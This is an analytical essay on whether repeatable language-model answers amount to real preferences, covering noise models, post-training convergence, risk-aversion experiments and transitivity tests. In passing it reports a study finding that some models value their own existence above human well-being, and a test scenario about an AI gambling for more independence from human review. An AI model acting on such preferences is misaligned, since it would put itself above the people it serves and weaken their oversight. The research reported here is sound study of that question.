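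Irrelevant additions to the prompt shifted the scores, and so did a change of temperature. A shift in the average score when the wording changes shows that the wording divergence is above zero, because identical answer distributions would have identical averages. It doesn't show how large the divergence is, and the absence of a shift wouldn't prove that the divergence is zero, since two quite different distributions can have the same average. Temperature is a separate source of variation, so a study measuring the wording divergence has to hold it fixed.

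Tagliabue and Dung report that the answers changed with the prompt but kept some narrower kinds of consistency, so the changes were not simply noise. The models therefore look less like the coin-flipping model in the table and more like one whose answers depend on the prompt. A researcher who used only one version of the questionnaire could easily mistake such answers for a settled self-assessment.

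Tagliabue and Dung argue that stable scores would have been some evidence that the models were responding to the meaning of the questions. Unstable scores are harder to interpret, because a model might have no welfare states to report, or it might have them but be unable to detect or describe them. Tagliabue and Dung therefore treat the shifts in scores as evidence against the questionnaire as a measure of welfare, and say they remain uncertain whether any of their methods measures it.

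## Why an answer can be repeatable without being a commitment

Suppose a model picks the library in all of a thousand fresh conversations at temperature 1. It might strongly prefer libraries, or it might prefer them only slightly but choose with little randomness. Training might have narrowed its answers to every kind of question. The model might also be doing a calculation that always has the same result, or habitually choosing whichever option comes first. The entropy is zero in each case, so we need some other observation to distinguish these explanations.

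### Strong preferences and low noise

Economists often describe inconsistent choices with a *random-utility model*. Each option has a fixed utility, which is a number for how much the chooser values it. Every time the choice comes up, random noise shifts each option's utility up or down, and the chooser takes the option with the higher total. Write U(library) and U(pool) for the two utilities and s for the size of the noise. If the noise on each option follows a Gumbel distribution, which is the usual assumption, the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, and

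P(library) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(library) − U(pool)) / s))

The probability depends only on the difference in utility divided by the noise, so a large difference with a lot of noise can give the same answer distribution as a small difference with little noise.

| Difference in utility | Noise | Library's share | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 2 | 99.3% | 0.06 |
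| 1 | 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.06 |

Ranking models by entropy can therefore make a weaker preference look stronger than a strong one. The difference in the bottom row is a quarter of the one in the top row, but the entropy is only about a ninth as high.

Temperature plays the same role in the formula for a single token as noise does here, so lowering it makes a slight preference look firm. But temperature is only the part of the noise that researchers can set. Training can also change how sharply a model's scores separate two options, and nobody can tell from the replies alone whether it did this by changing what the model favours or by making its choices less random.

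Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, faced this problem when they estimated how much models care about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They used the logistic rule with a *precision* parameter, one divided by the noise. They also required the weights on the different goals to add up to one, because the overall size of the weights would otherwise be confounded with precision. Their estimates are therefore relative priorities, such as caring twice as much about money as about equality, not absolute strengths. They also note that low precision could mean that a model evaluates the options badly or that it chooses erratically between options it has evaluated well.

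Their model also includes *lapses*, in which the choice is random whatever the options are worth. Lapses keep the entropy above zero however strong the preference is. If a language model lapses 5% of the time on a two-option question, it gives the less common answer at least 2.5% of the time, so the entropy is at least 0.17 bits.

A trade-off can distinguish a strong preference from low noise. Suppose that, for both models in the top two rows of the table, each £1 million the pool saves the town adds one unit to the pool's utility. The model in the top row then splits its answers evenly when the pool saves £4 million, and the model below it does so at £400,000. Noise doesn't affect either figure, because at an even split the difference in utility is zero, and so is its ratio to the noise. It affects only how gradually the answers change around that point.

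This works only if both models value money equally. If the model in the second row also valued money a tenth as much, both models would switch at £4 million, and their choices would match at every price. Choices can show only how strong a preference is relative to another preference.

Rewording the question can also distinguish the two models. Suppose an option gains one unit of utility when it is listed first. With the pool first, the model in the top row still picks the library 82% of the time, while the model in the second row picks it only 5% of the time. A model with a small difference in utility between the options and very little noise therefore gives highly repeatable answers that a trivial change can reverse.

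### Narrow answers where nothing is at stake

Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor, or *base model*, into an assistant. It makes the model's answers less varied, even when there is no reason to favour one answer over another.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared base and post-trained models on eight prompts that leave the subject open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 completions of each prompt at temperature 1 and recorded the topic of each completion. On all eight prompts, the post-trained model chose fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the completions.

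The post-trained model's topic seems to be set before it writes the first word. When G. and Lindsey started its answer with a few words on a subject they supplied, such as "Haggis is", the tokens that followed had higher entropy than when they had asked about haggis in the prompt. In the base model, the entropy was lower.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, looked for the same narrowing in many more models. He asked 105 models for a one-word example from each of 96 categories, such as trees, tools and cheeses, and asked each model every question eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, so most models must have said it nearly every time. "Hammer" made up 95% for tools and "Sahara" 99% for deserts. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

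Models don't simply give the most common word. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the top answer was also the most frequent word in general English among all the answers models gave. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when models were asked for a vegetable, 92% of the 828 answers were "carrot" and only 4 answers were "potato".

Some models have unusual answers that are just as repeatable. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times. After eight matching replies, the combined probability of other answers could still be as high as 31%. But few people would consider even eight hundred matching replies evidence that the model is committed to gouda.

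Parikh also measured the narrowing at each stage of training, using open models whose developers published a version from each one. The stages were fine-tuning on example replies, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. He sampled 20 answers per category at each stage, and the table gives the average entropy in bits.

| Model | Base | After example replies | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
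|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.04 | 1.87 | 1.49 | 1.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.88 | 3.00 |

For the largest model, the fall in entropy is like going from nine equally likely answers to two. Most of the fall came from the example replies. Its exact size is uncertain because base models often continue the text instead of answering, which adds variety unrelated to their answers, while 20 samples are too few to catch all of their rare answers.

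The base models already leaned towards the popular answers. Parikh took the half-dozen or so answers that the 105 models gave most often in each category and checked how the base models ranked them. The base models put the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning didn't raise that share, but in the largest model it raised the average probability of the popular answer, relative to the other candidates, from 0.44 to 0.58. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) similarly finds that answers already converge strongly after fine-tuning on examples, that training a model to follow an answer format is enough to elicit this convergence, and that base models also converge under some prompts.

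In the logistic formula, this looks more like a drop in noise than a new preference, because the answers stay in much the same order while the top answer's lead grows. But the formula can't show which it is, for the reason already given.

The effect depends on how a developer trains the model. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base. Parikh found that V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7. The two models' most common answers differed in 40 categories.

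Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, also found that the training data matter. They compared several versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, sampling 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the replies differed in meaning. The version fine-tuned on written-out reasoning from two other models lost 62% of the base model's diversity at that stage. A version that went on to train on a broader mix of examples ended up with about as little diversity, but lost more during training on preference pairs. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

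The reasoning model's replies lost 78% of their variety on a set of conversations about contested values, one of the largest losses. The replies became more alike only in wording and subject. When Karouzos and colleagues ran a classifier over pairs of replies, it still found more contradiction than agreement. The researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of views or confusion. Either way, a measure of similarity would have made the model's positions look firmer than they were.

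Switching off visible reasoning did not restore the variety on any kind of task, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the narrowing. It can still add to it, since 22 of the 25 models that Parikh could run with reasoning on or off gave more conventional answers with it on.

Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the drop in diversity among all replies with the drop among correct replies only. When they counted only correct replies, 83% of the drop remained on a task that tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Questions about preferences have no correct replies, so researchers can't make this correction for the library question.

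Researchers can use trivial questions as a baseline. DeepSeek V3-0324 was unanimous in 36% of Parikh's categories. If it were also unanimous in eight replies on 36% of a set of moral dilemmas, that would be no evidence that its moral preferences are stronger than its trivial ones. The two sets of questions need the same number of options and samples, and similar formats. If unanimity were much more common on the dilemmas, it would need some explanation beyond general narrowing.

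Giving a model a small reason to change its answer would test whether that answer is a default or a commitment. If the prompt mentions that a user is collecting names of trees and already has "oak", a model that answers "oak" only by default should switch at once. A model that picks the library should switch about as easily if that choice is also a default, but should need a stronger reason if the choice reflects a stable preference.

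### A calculation that gives the same result every time

Some answers are stable because the model works them out. Mikaelson and colleagues at Rethink Priorities came to suspect this while studying how models gamble.

In their token game, the model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble on 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 tokens on average. The team tested each whole sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens 50 times, so one version of the prompt took 550 replies. They then fitted a logistic curve to the share of replies that chose the sure amount. The amount at which the curve crosses 50% is the point of indifference, which economists call the *certainty equivalent*. If it is below the gamble's average value, the model is averse to risk.

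The team then varied the prompt by changing the answer format, the order of the options, and whether the model received all 11 amounts together or one at a time. *Structural variants* rewrote the prompt without changing the facts, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times" or by using the style of a legal contract, a game show or a detective novel. *Semantic variants* added a sentence such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My poker group will see your answer". The paper reports 37 structural and 31 semantic variants. However, its appendix lists only 30 structural variants besides the original prompt, and the 31 semantic variants include the unchanged prompt.

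Four current models took the full test at temperature 1. The first row of the table gives the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stayed the same. The other rows give the largest difference between versions. All figures are in game tokens.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repetition) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
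| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or one at a time | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger numbers mean less stability, so Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four. The zeros make the other three look a little more stable than they are, because the team left out the fifth of the results that varied most for the structural and semantic variants. The sure amounts also go up in whole tokens, so a model's preference can shift by a fraction of a token without changing any of its answers.

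Some of the changes in Claude Opus 5's answers may also be reasonable. The semantic variants include telling the model that the tokens matter a great deal and telling it that they are useless, and a person might well gamble differently in those two cases.

Three of the four models therefore pass tests of both repetition and rewording, whereas fixed-prompt entropy could have tested only repetition. Mikaelson and colleagues doubt that this stability reflects a deep attitude to risk. They also tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations and found that newer models were more stable and closer to risk neutrality. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They hypothesize that newer models more often calculate the gamble's average payoff and choose the larger number, a method that gives the same answer however someone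 phrases the question.

Several results fit this. The older models came closer to neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.50 whether it played for itself, a person or another AI system, and stayed the same when the tokens determined how much computing power or money the recipient would get. Kimi K3, by contrast, had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a person.

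Better arithmetic doesn't fully explain how the newer models differ, because older ones usually worked out the average correctly too, but then chose based on the details of the situation instead. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the written explanations for choices in the money version of the game and in a set of realistic stories. Among choices that followed the higher average, the share explained without considering the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The team acknowledges that written explanations may not reveal the real cause of a choice, but these explanations match the choices the models made.

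If models are stable because they calculate the average, they should be less stable when they depart from it. The team tested this prediction with stories in which models were usually cautious. It held in three stories where a bad result only meant less of something, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In these, changes to the prompt moved the certainty equivalent by 15–24% of its possible range. The prediction failed in three *threshold scenarios*, where a bad result had a definite consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. The models were just as far from the average in these, but the same changes moved the certainty equivalent by only 1–6%.

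Mikaelson and colleagues therefore suggest that stability comes from having one clear rule to follow, whatever the rule is. "Choose the higher average" is such a rule, and so is "never let the bridge close". When the prompt doesn't settle which rule applies, the model has to choose one each time, and small changes can alter its choice. They call this theory tentative, and it is based on only six stories. But it explains the threshold scenarios, which the hypothesis about averages does not.

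Following a rule is compatible with having a preference. Economists count risk neutrality as an attitude to risk, and someone who refuses to endanger a bridge plainly cares about something. But it is hard to know how far the rule extends. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly stable in the token game, but its results differed in a test with larger sums.

In that test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10. At $10 million it was about 8% risk-averse, meaning it treated a sure $9.2 million as equal to an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Risk aversion rose from about 5% to 15% in Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% in Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of neutrality throughout. The prompt stated the gamble's average value, so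 mistakes in calculating it can't explain the change.

Greater caution with $10 million is sensible for most people, and the models may have learned it from human writing or from training that rewards caution. In the first experiment, even a near-perfect stability score described only how GPT-5.6 Sol played one small game. To detect a rule, researchers need to change something the calculation leaves out, such as the stakes or the person affected, and see whether the choice changes as the supposed preference implies.

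### Defaults to a position, a format or a refusal

A model that always takes the first option can have zero entropy on any one prompt, but its answer changes when the options are swapped. The answer format can also affect what a model says. When Parikh asked for a painter in one word, 59% of the answers were "Picasso". Without the length limit, the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh, whose full name doesn't fit in one word. The noun mattered too. When asked for "a gemstone", the models said "diamond" 30% of the time. In a rerun with 44 of the models, asking for "a precious stone" raised that to 88%.

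Refusals can also depend on the order of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so often. In one story, an AI system chooses between a fixed amount of independence from human review and a gamble on getting more. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the fixed amount came first. The entropy of whether it refused was 0.50 bits with the gamble first and 0.08 bits with the fixed amount first. Pooling the two orders gives 0.99 bits, of which 0.70 is wording divergence.

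Depending on whether a researcher used only the first order or only the second, they would conclude that the topic is close to off limits or that the model is almost always willing to answer. The refusals came with a safety filter code that gave no reason, so the model may not have chosen to refuse. A filter that blocks every reply to a question would produce zero entropy without any decision by the model.

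When one conversation contains several choices, a model can also default to repeating its last answer. Abels and colleagues include a separate term for this in their formula, so that repetition isn't counted as a preference for the result.

### Settling on an answer within one reply

Some researchers use "commitment" to mean the point in a reply at which a model's answer stops changing. A model can reach that point in every reply even if its final answers differ between replies.

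Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, studied the small model Qwen3-4B on simple tasks, such as saying whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write several lines before giving its verdict. After each token, the team calculated how likely it was to go on to answer "yes" or "no". They counted the model as committed once its final answer had a probability of at least 88% and stayed ahead from then until the verdict. On average, the model committed 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the task and wording.

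In eight replies to a task comparing two sums, the model also settled on a wrong answer early, on average about 19 tokens before stating it.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why one test of commitment is uninformative. A researcher could stop the model halfway through a reply, let it finish at temperature 0, and find that it always reaches the same answer. But if the original reply was also generated at temperature 0, the model will produce the same text again, even if two answers were almost equally likely until the last word.

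Most of their replies were generated at temperature 0, so those replies show little about how a model varies. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled at temperature 0.7 in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, had to move through a small maze, pick up a key and unlock a door. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose a direction immediately and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The most probable move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

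The model began with only a weak lean, so another run from the same position might have ended with a different move. The 0.92 measures the model's confidence in an answer it had nearly reached, and it would be high even if the choices split evenly across runs.

Suppose half of a model's replies to the library question begin with reasoning that leads to the library 99% of the time, and the other half with reasoning that leads to the pool 99% of the time. The entropy of the answer is then 0.08 bits near the end of each reply, but 1 bit across replies. The other 0.92 bits come from differences in the reasoning. The calculation is the same as for wording divergence, with lines of reasoning in place of wordings.

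A researcher can measure when a model settles on an answer by saving partial replies and sampling many continuations of each. If the answers already agree when the model starts from the prompt alone, it favours that answer across replies. If they agree only when it starts from late in the same reply, the reasoning sampled in that reply determined the answer. The food prompts are closer to the first case, because G. and Lindsey's post-trained model had mostly settled on a topic before it wrote anything.

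### When a reliable tendency counts as a preference

Another objection is that most of these distinctions don't matter. On a *dispositional* account, to prefer the library is just to be disposed to choose it in suitable circumstances. People get their tastes from their parents, schools and advertising, and a woman who grew up in a house where everyone drank tea can still really prefer it. By the same reasoning, a model can really prefer something even if post-training produced the preference or the model is following a rule.

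This view is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to settle whether language models have feelings or desires, and it fits the way economists infer preferences from choices. It also suits a company that wants to know what its product will recommend. If a model picks the library under every wording until choosing the pool would save the town £4 million, the company can predict the model's advice without knowing how it works internally.

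The account also makes the scale problem less serious. A slight preference that a model acts on reliably is still a preference, though it is a mistake to call it a strong one.

But someone who holds this view still has to say what the model is disposed to do. If a model always takes the first option and the library is listed first, "prefers the library" misdescribes its disposition. Zero entropy on one prompt shows only that the model is disposed to answer that prompt in that way. The dispute is then about which circumstances count as suitable, and a dispositional account needs evidence from rewording and trade-offs as much as any other account does.

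A model that names oak whenever someone asks for a tree is harder to classify. It gives the same answer when the question is repeated, and perhaps when it is reworded, so someone could call this a minimal preference for oak. A stricter test is whether the model also chooses oak when the choice has consequences, such as when a user wants a tree for a small wet garden or a picture for a wall. If it recommends an alder for the garden and cherry blossom for the wall, "oak" is just the word it produces when asked for an example.

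The stricter view seems more useful, because people ascribe preferences mainly to predict choices they haven't yet seen. For the same reason, the cause of a tendency matters even on a dispositional account. Two models can have given identical answers so far and still differ in what they do next. A model that follows a rule about averages should apply it to new problems with numbers in them, while a model whose default depends on a one-word format should lose that default without the format.

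### Indifference and the even split

High entropy can mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that splits its answers evenly between the library and the pool may be stably indifferent between them. When two options have equal value, the logistic formula gives a 50/50 split at any noise level.

A first check is to vary the wording by swapping the options' order or labels. An indifferent model should stay near 50/50, so its pooled entropy should be about 1 bit and its wording divergence about zero. A model that answers at random regardless of the options would also pass.

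Improving one option slightly can show why a model splits evenly between two options. Suppose the pool gains a benefit worth one unit of utility. An indifferent model with noise of 0.2 goes from choosing the pool 50% of the time to 99.3%. A model with noise of 10 rises only to 52.5%, and one that ignores the options stays at 50%. A large jump after a small improvement shows that the model had compared the options and found them about equal.

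If the split doesn't move, the cause may be noise, or the options may be hard to compare. Someone torn between two careers may remain torn after one offers slightly better pay, because the careers are hard to compare rather than equal. Philosophers use this kind of case to distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Testing a model with a series of larger improvements would help separate the two explanations. If its choices are noisy, the split should shift gradually from the start. If the options are hard to compare, the split might stay near even until the improvement is large.

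An indifferent model may also give the same answer every time. Even when the prompt offers no neutral option, it can give a default answer, as most models do when asked to name a tree.

The token game may contain an example. A certainty equivalent of about 9.5, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, implies that the model chose the gamble over 9 guaranteed tokens, but chose 10 guaranteed tokens over the gamble. At 10 tokens the two options have the same average value, so a model that cared only about averages would be indifferent, yet GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have chosen the guaranteed tokens almost every time. It could be breaking ties in favour of certainty, or it could be willing to accept a slightly lower average to avoid risk. Offering it a choice between 99 guaranteed tokens and an even chance of 200 or nothing would help to show which, because a model that only breaks ties would take the gamble.

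## Testing whether a repeatable answer behaves like a preference

Asking a model about the library and the pool many times, in many wordings, still tests only one choice. If the model has a preference, it should also show in choices among other options, in the same choice under different circumstances, and in what the model does when nobody asks what it favours. Adding a third option is the smallest step beyond repetition.

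### Firm answers that form a cycle

Suppose the town could also build a park. A researcher asks a model about each pair of options 100 times, in both orders. The model always picks the library over the pool, the pool over the park, and the park over the library. Entropy and wording divergence are zero for every pair, but no ranking fits all three answers, as with the friend's tea, coffee and cocoa. The model's choices violate *transitivity*, which requires that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If a council paid a small fee to switch plans each time the model picked another plan over the current one, it would cycle through the three plans until it ran out of money.

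To test for transitivity, a researcher asks a model about every pair in a set of options, notes the more frequent answer for each pair, and looks for cycles. A model can easily pass by luck when the set is small. With three options there are three pairs, and the answers can form eight patterns. Only two of these are cycles, so a model that answered at random would pass 75% of the time. With seven options there are 21 pairs and about 2.1 million patterns, of which only 5,040 fit a ranking, so the same model would pass 0.24% of the time.

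A cycle is weaker evidence against a preference when the answers vary. Suppose a model ranks library > pool > park in a third of conversations, pool > park > library in another third, and park > library > pool in the rest. The library then beats the pool, the pool beats the park, and the park beats the library, each in two thirds of conversations. The most frequent answers form a cycle, even though the model follows a consistent ranking in every conversation. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three answers in a cycle, so this explanation works only if the percentages for those answers add up to 200 or less. When every answer is unanimous, they add up to 300. Low entropy therefore makes a cycle harder to reconcile with any preference.

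Passing is weaker evidence for a preference than failing is against one. A model that always picked the option that came first alphabetically would choose the library over the park and the park over the pool, regardless of the order in which they were listed or how often the question was repeated, and would never produce a cycle.

### Seven moral principles in pairs

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Each prompt showed two one-sentence stories and asked which was morally worse. Each story was about someone violating one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. The team sorted the stories into six sets by people's severity ratings and ran all 21 pairs in each set in both orders, which made 60 sets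 of choices across the five models. They read the probabilities of the two answers from the first token, with reasoning switched off.

They applied three standards to each set:

- One ranking fits the more probable answer in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed (60%).
- One ranking fits, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 90% in every pair, which means at most 0.47 bits of entropy per pair. Only 8 sets passed (13%).
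- A mixture of rankings could have produced the probabilities. This time 13 sets passed (22%).

A set can pass the first standard and fail the last. If the library always beats the pool and the pool always beats the park, then every ranking in a mixture must put the library above the park, so no mixture fits a model that splits evenly between the library and the park.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that the rankings are mostly weak or unstable. But 60% is far above the 0.24% expected from random answers, so the choices have some structure. GPT-5.2 met the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6.

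The order of the stories may account for some of that structure. Reversing it changed the ranking or the particular cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. A habit of picking the first story could even help a model pass. If the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would produce a perfect ranking in one order and its exact reverse in the other. Researchers should therefore test each order separately and check that the rankings match.

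Many studies average the orders instead, but Wasson and colleagues show that averaging can create a ranking that appears in none of the separate sets.

| How often the first option wins | Prompt version 1 | Prompt version 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library against pool | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Pool against park | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Library against park | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Each version has a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions, but averaging them gives a consistent ranking of library, pool, park. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models met the first and third standards. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's separate rankings.

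An exact match is a strict test when there are 5,040 possible rankings, and the rankings partly agreed even without averaging. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that had a ranking. However, in every set, people had also rated the stories about physical harm as more severe than those about disloyalty, so the models may have been ranking the stories by severity rather than ranking the principles.

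Models seem to choose more coherently when the options come with numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. They also added a third investment that a sensible investor would ignore because it was clearly worse than one of the other two. This changed how strongly models favoured one of the original two over the other, as did moving an investment to another place in the list. The ranking usually stayed the same, so these changes affected the chosen option only when the model was close to indifferent.

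### Moral choices under constraints

Economists have a stricter test that uses choices from many overlapping menus. Choosing the library when the pool was also on offer reveals a preference for the library. If the same town later chooses the pool when it could have had the library and money left over, the two choices contradict each other. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of several choices. Choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some utility function could explain them all.

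*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied the test to 39 models from 2024. It used five statements, such as "It is morally acceptable to withhold the truth if it prevents emotional harm", each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. In each of 160 rounds, the model saw 100 combinations of answers to all five statements and chose the one that best fitted its preferences. Each round limited the combinations with a different constraint, so that getting closer to one preferred answer usually meant moving further from another.

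Seror scored each model by how much he had to loosen the constraints to remove the contradictions among its choices. He then compared each model's score with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same menus. Seven models scored better than at least 95% of the random choosers, and he concludes that at least one model from each major provider acted as if guided by approximately stable moral preferences.

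That conclusion is generous, because about two of the 39 models would have passed even if all of them had chosen at random. Seven passed, which is more than luck would explain, but one or two of those may well have been lucky, and the test can't identify them. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model. The other 32 models did not do well enough to rule out random choice, but that doesn't show that they chose at random.

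Several models answered "Option 1" throughout. A researcher who recorded only the option number would have measured an entropy of zero. But the menu listed its combinations at random, so always choosing the first meant choosing moral positions at random. A Mistral model described one of its answers as "just a random selection" in a note it added.

### Utilities fitted to pairwise choices

Instead of only checking for contradictions, researchers can fit a utility to every option and test how well the utilities predict choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made this method popular for language models. They used a *Thurstonian model*, which is like the logistic formula for noisy choices except that the noise follows a normal distribution. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

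P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices.

Suppose a model picks the library over the pool 84% of the time and the pool over the park 84% of the time. If the noise is the same for all three options, each gap in utility is one unit of noise. The library and the park are then two units apart, so the fitted utilities predict that the model will pick the library over the park about 98% of the time. The researcher can test this prediction on library-versus-park answers left out of the fit. If the model usually picks the park, the utilities have failed to predict its choices, even if its answers to each question were consistent.

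Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, swapped the order, and pooled the answers. Larger models gave more decisive answers. The researchers acknowledge that decisiveness alone doesn't distinguish coherent preferences from random ones, so they also drew sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle fell below 1%. Utilities fitted to the answers also matched the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They concluded that "value systems" emerge in language models in a meaningful sense, including some that put the model's own existence above human well-being.

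The low rate of cycles is evidence of structure, because firm answers without a ranking would form cycles about a quarter of the time. But the rate also depends on noise. If a model has a perfect ranking but departs from it in 10% of its answers, sampling one answer per pair will produce a cycle 9% of the time, compared with about 1% if it departs in 1% of its answers. A newer model could therefore have fewer cycles simply because its answers vary less.

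Wasson and colleagues object to any study that averages before it tests for structure, and their objection applies to pooling the two orders. For example, a model that habitually picks option A would look indifferent once the orders are pooled. The problem is probably milder here than in their example, since they averaged over different stories as well as different orders. Publishing the fit for each order would show how much the pooling matters.

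Temperature can change what the fitted noise measures. *Utility Engineering* describes pooling independent samples. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 classroom scenarios and accordingly sampled every pair ten times at temperature 1. Other researchers have used temperature 0, where a pair's pooled result is in effect 100/0, 50/50 or 0/100, depending on whether the answer changes with the order of the options. The fitted noise then reflects order effects and poor fit between pairs, not how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

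Critics can also accept the ranking but question its use. Fitted utilities summarise answers to questions of the form "Which would you prefer?", so a test outside that format is needed to show whether they predict anything else.

### Stated principles and concrete cases

A researcher can ask a model about a general principle, then check whether it follows that principle in specific cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 yes-or-no questions about principles of morality, risk, fairness and reciprocity. They asked each question in ten paraphrases and compared how often each model endorsed a principle with how often it followed that principle in specific cases. The two rates differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's rates differed by 100 points.

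A difference between a model's stated principle and its answer in a test case is an inconsistency only if the principle settles the case, and some of these principles don't. One question asks whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, a man choosing between two women. A model could believe that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the richer woman. Another question asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs. The matching case asks for the pronoun of a nurse or an engineer and allows only "she" or "he", so the model can't give a neutral answer.

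A change in context can also legitimately change an answer. People buy premium products more readily as a treat than for practical use, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models do too. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure. This is compatible with a stable preference, since a treat is a good reason to spend more. Researchers should therefore write down in advance which changes ought to affect the answer and in which direction.

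The length of the reply shouldn't affect what a model values. Nair and Wang (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* on five families of small models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas in which each possible action expresses values such as honesty or privacy. For short replies, they inferred a model's values from the actions it chose. For long replies, they asked the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on its most important values, and used GPT-4o to label the value behind each one.

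The two measures correlated only weakly, and so did measures from long replies of different lengths. Post-training improved the match slightly. The researchers also sampled ten long replies to each dilemma at temperature 0.9 and compared the values in them. For OLMo 7B, the values agreed poorly even across these repeated samples, which alone would keep the correlation with short replies low. The order of arguments may also be a poor measure, because a writer might start with the argument that is easiest to explain.

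### Cues that push in opposite directions

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a small cue can change a model's choice. They tested models from five families, with and without reasoning, on three sets of questions: which group of people to save from death, a test of social stereotypes, and everyday moral dilemmas. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with the same cue favouring the other. Most cues were one sentence long, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by one of the groups. Others cited a survey, made an emotional appeal or gave three examples of earlier choices.

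| Questions | Average shift from a cue | Average shift from simply rerunning the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Stereotypes | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Everyday dilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

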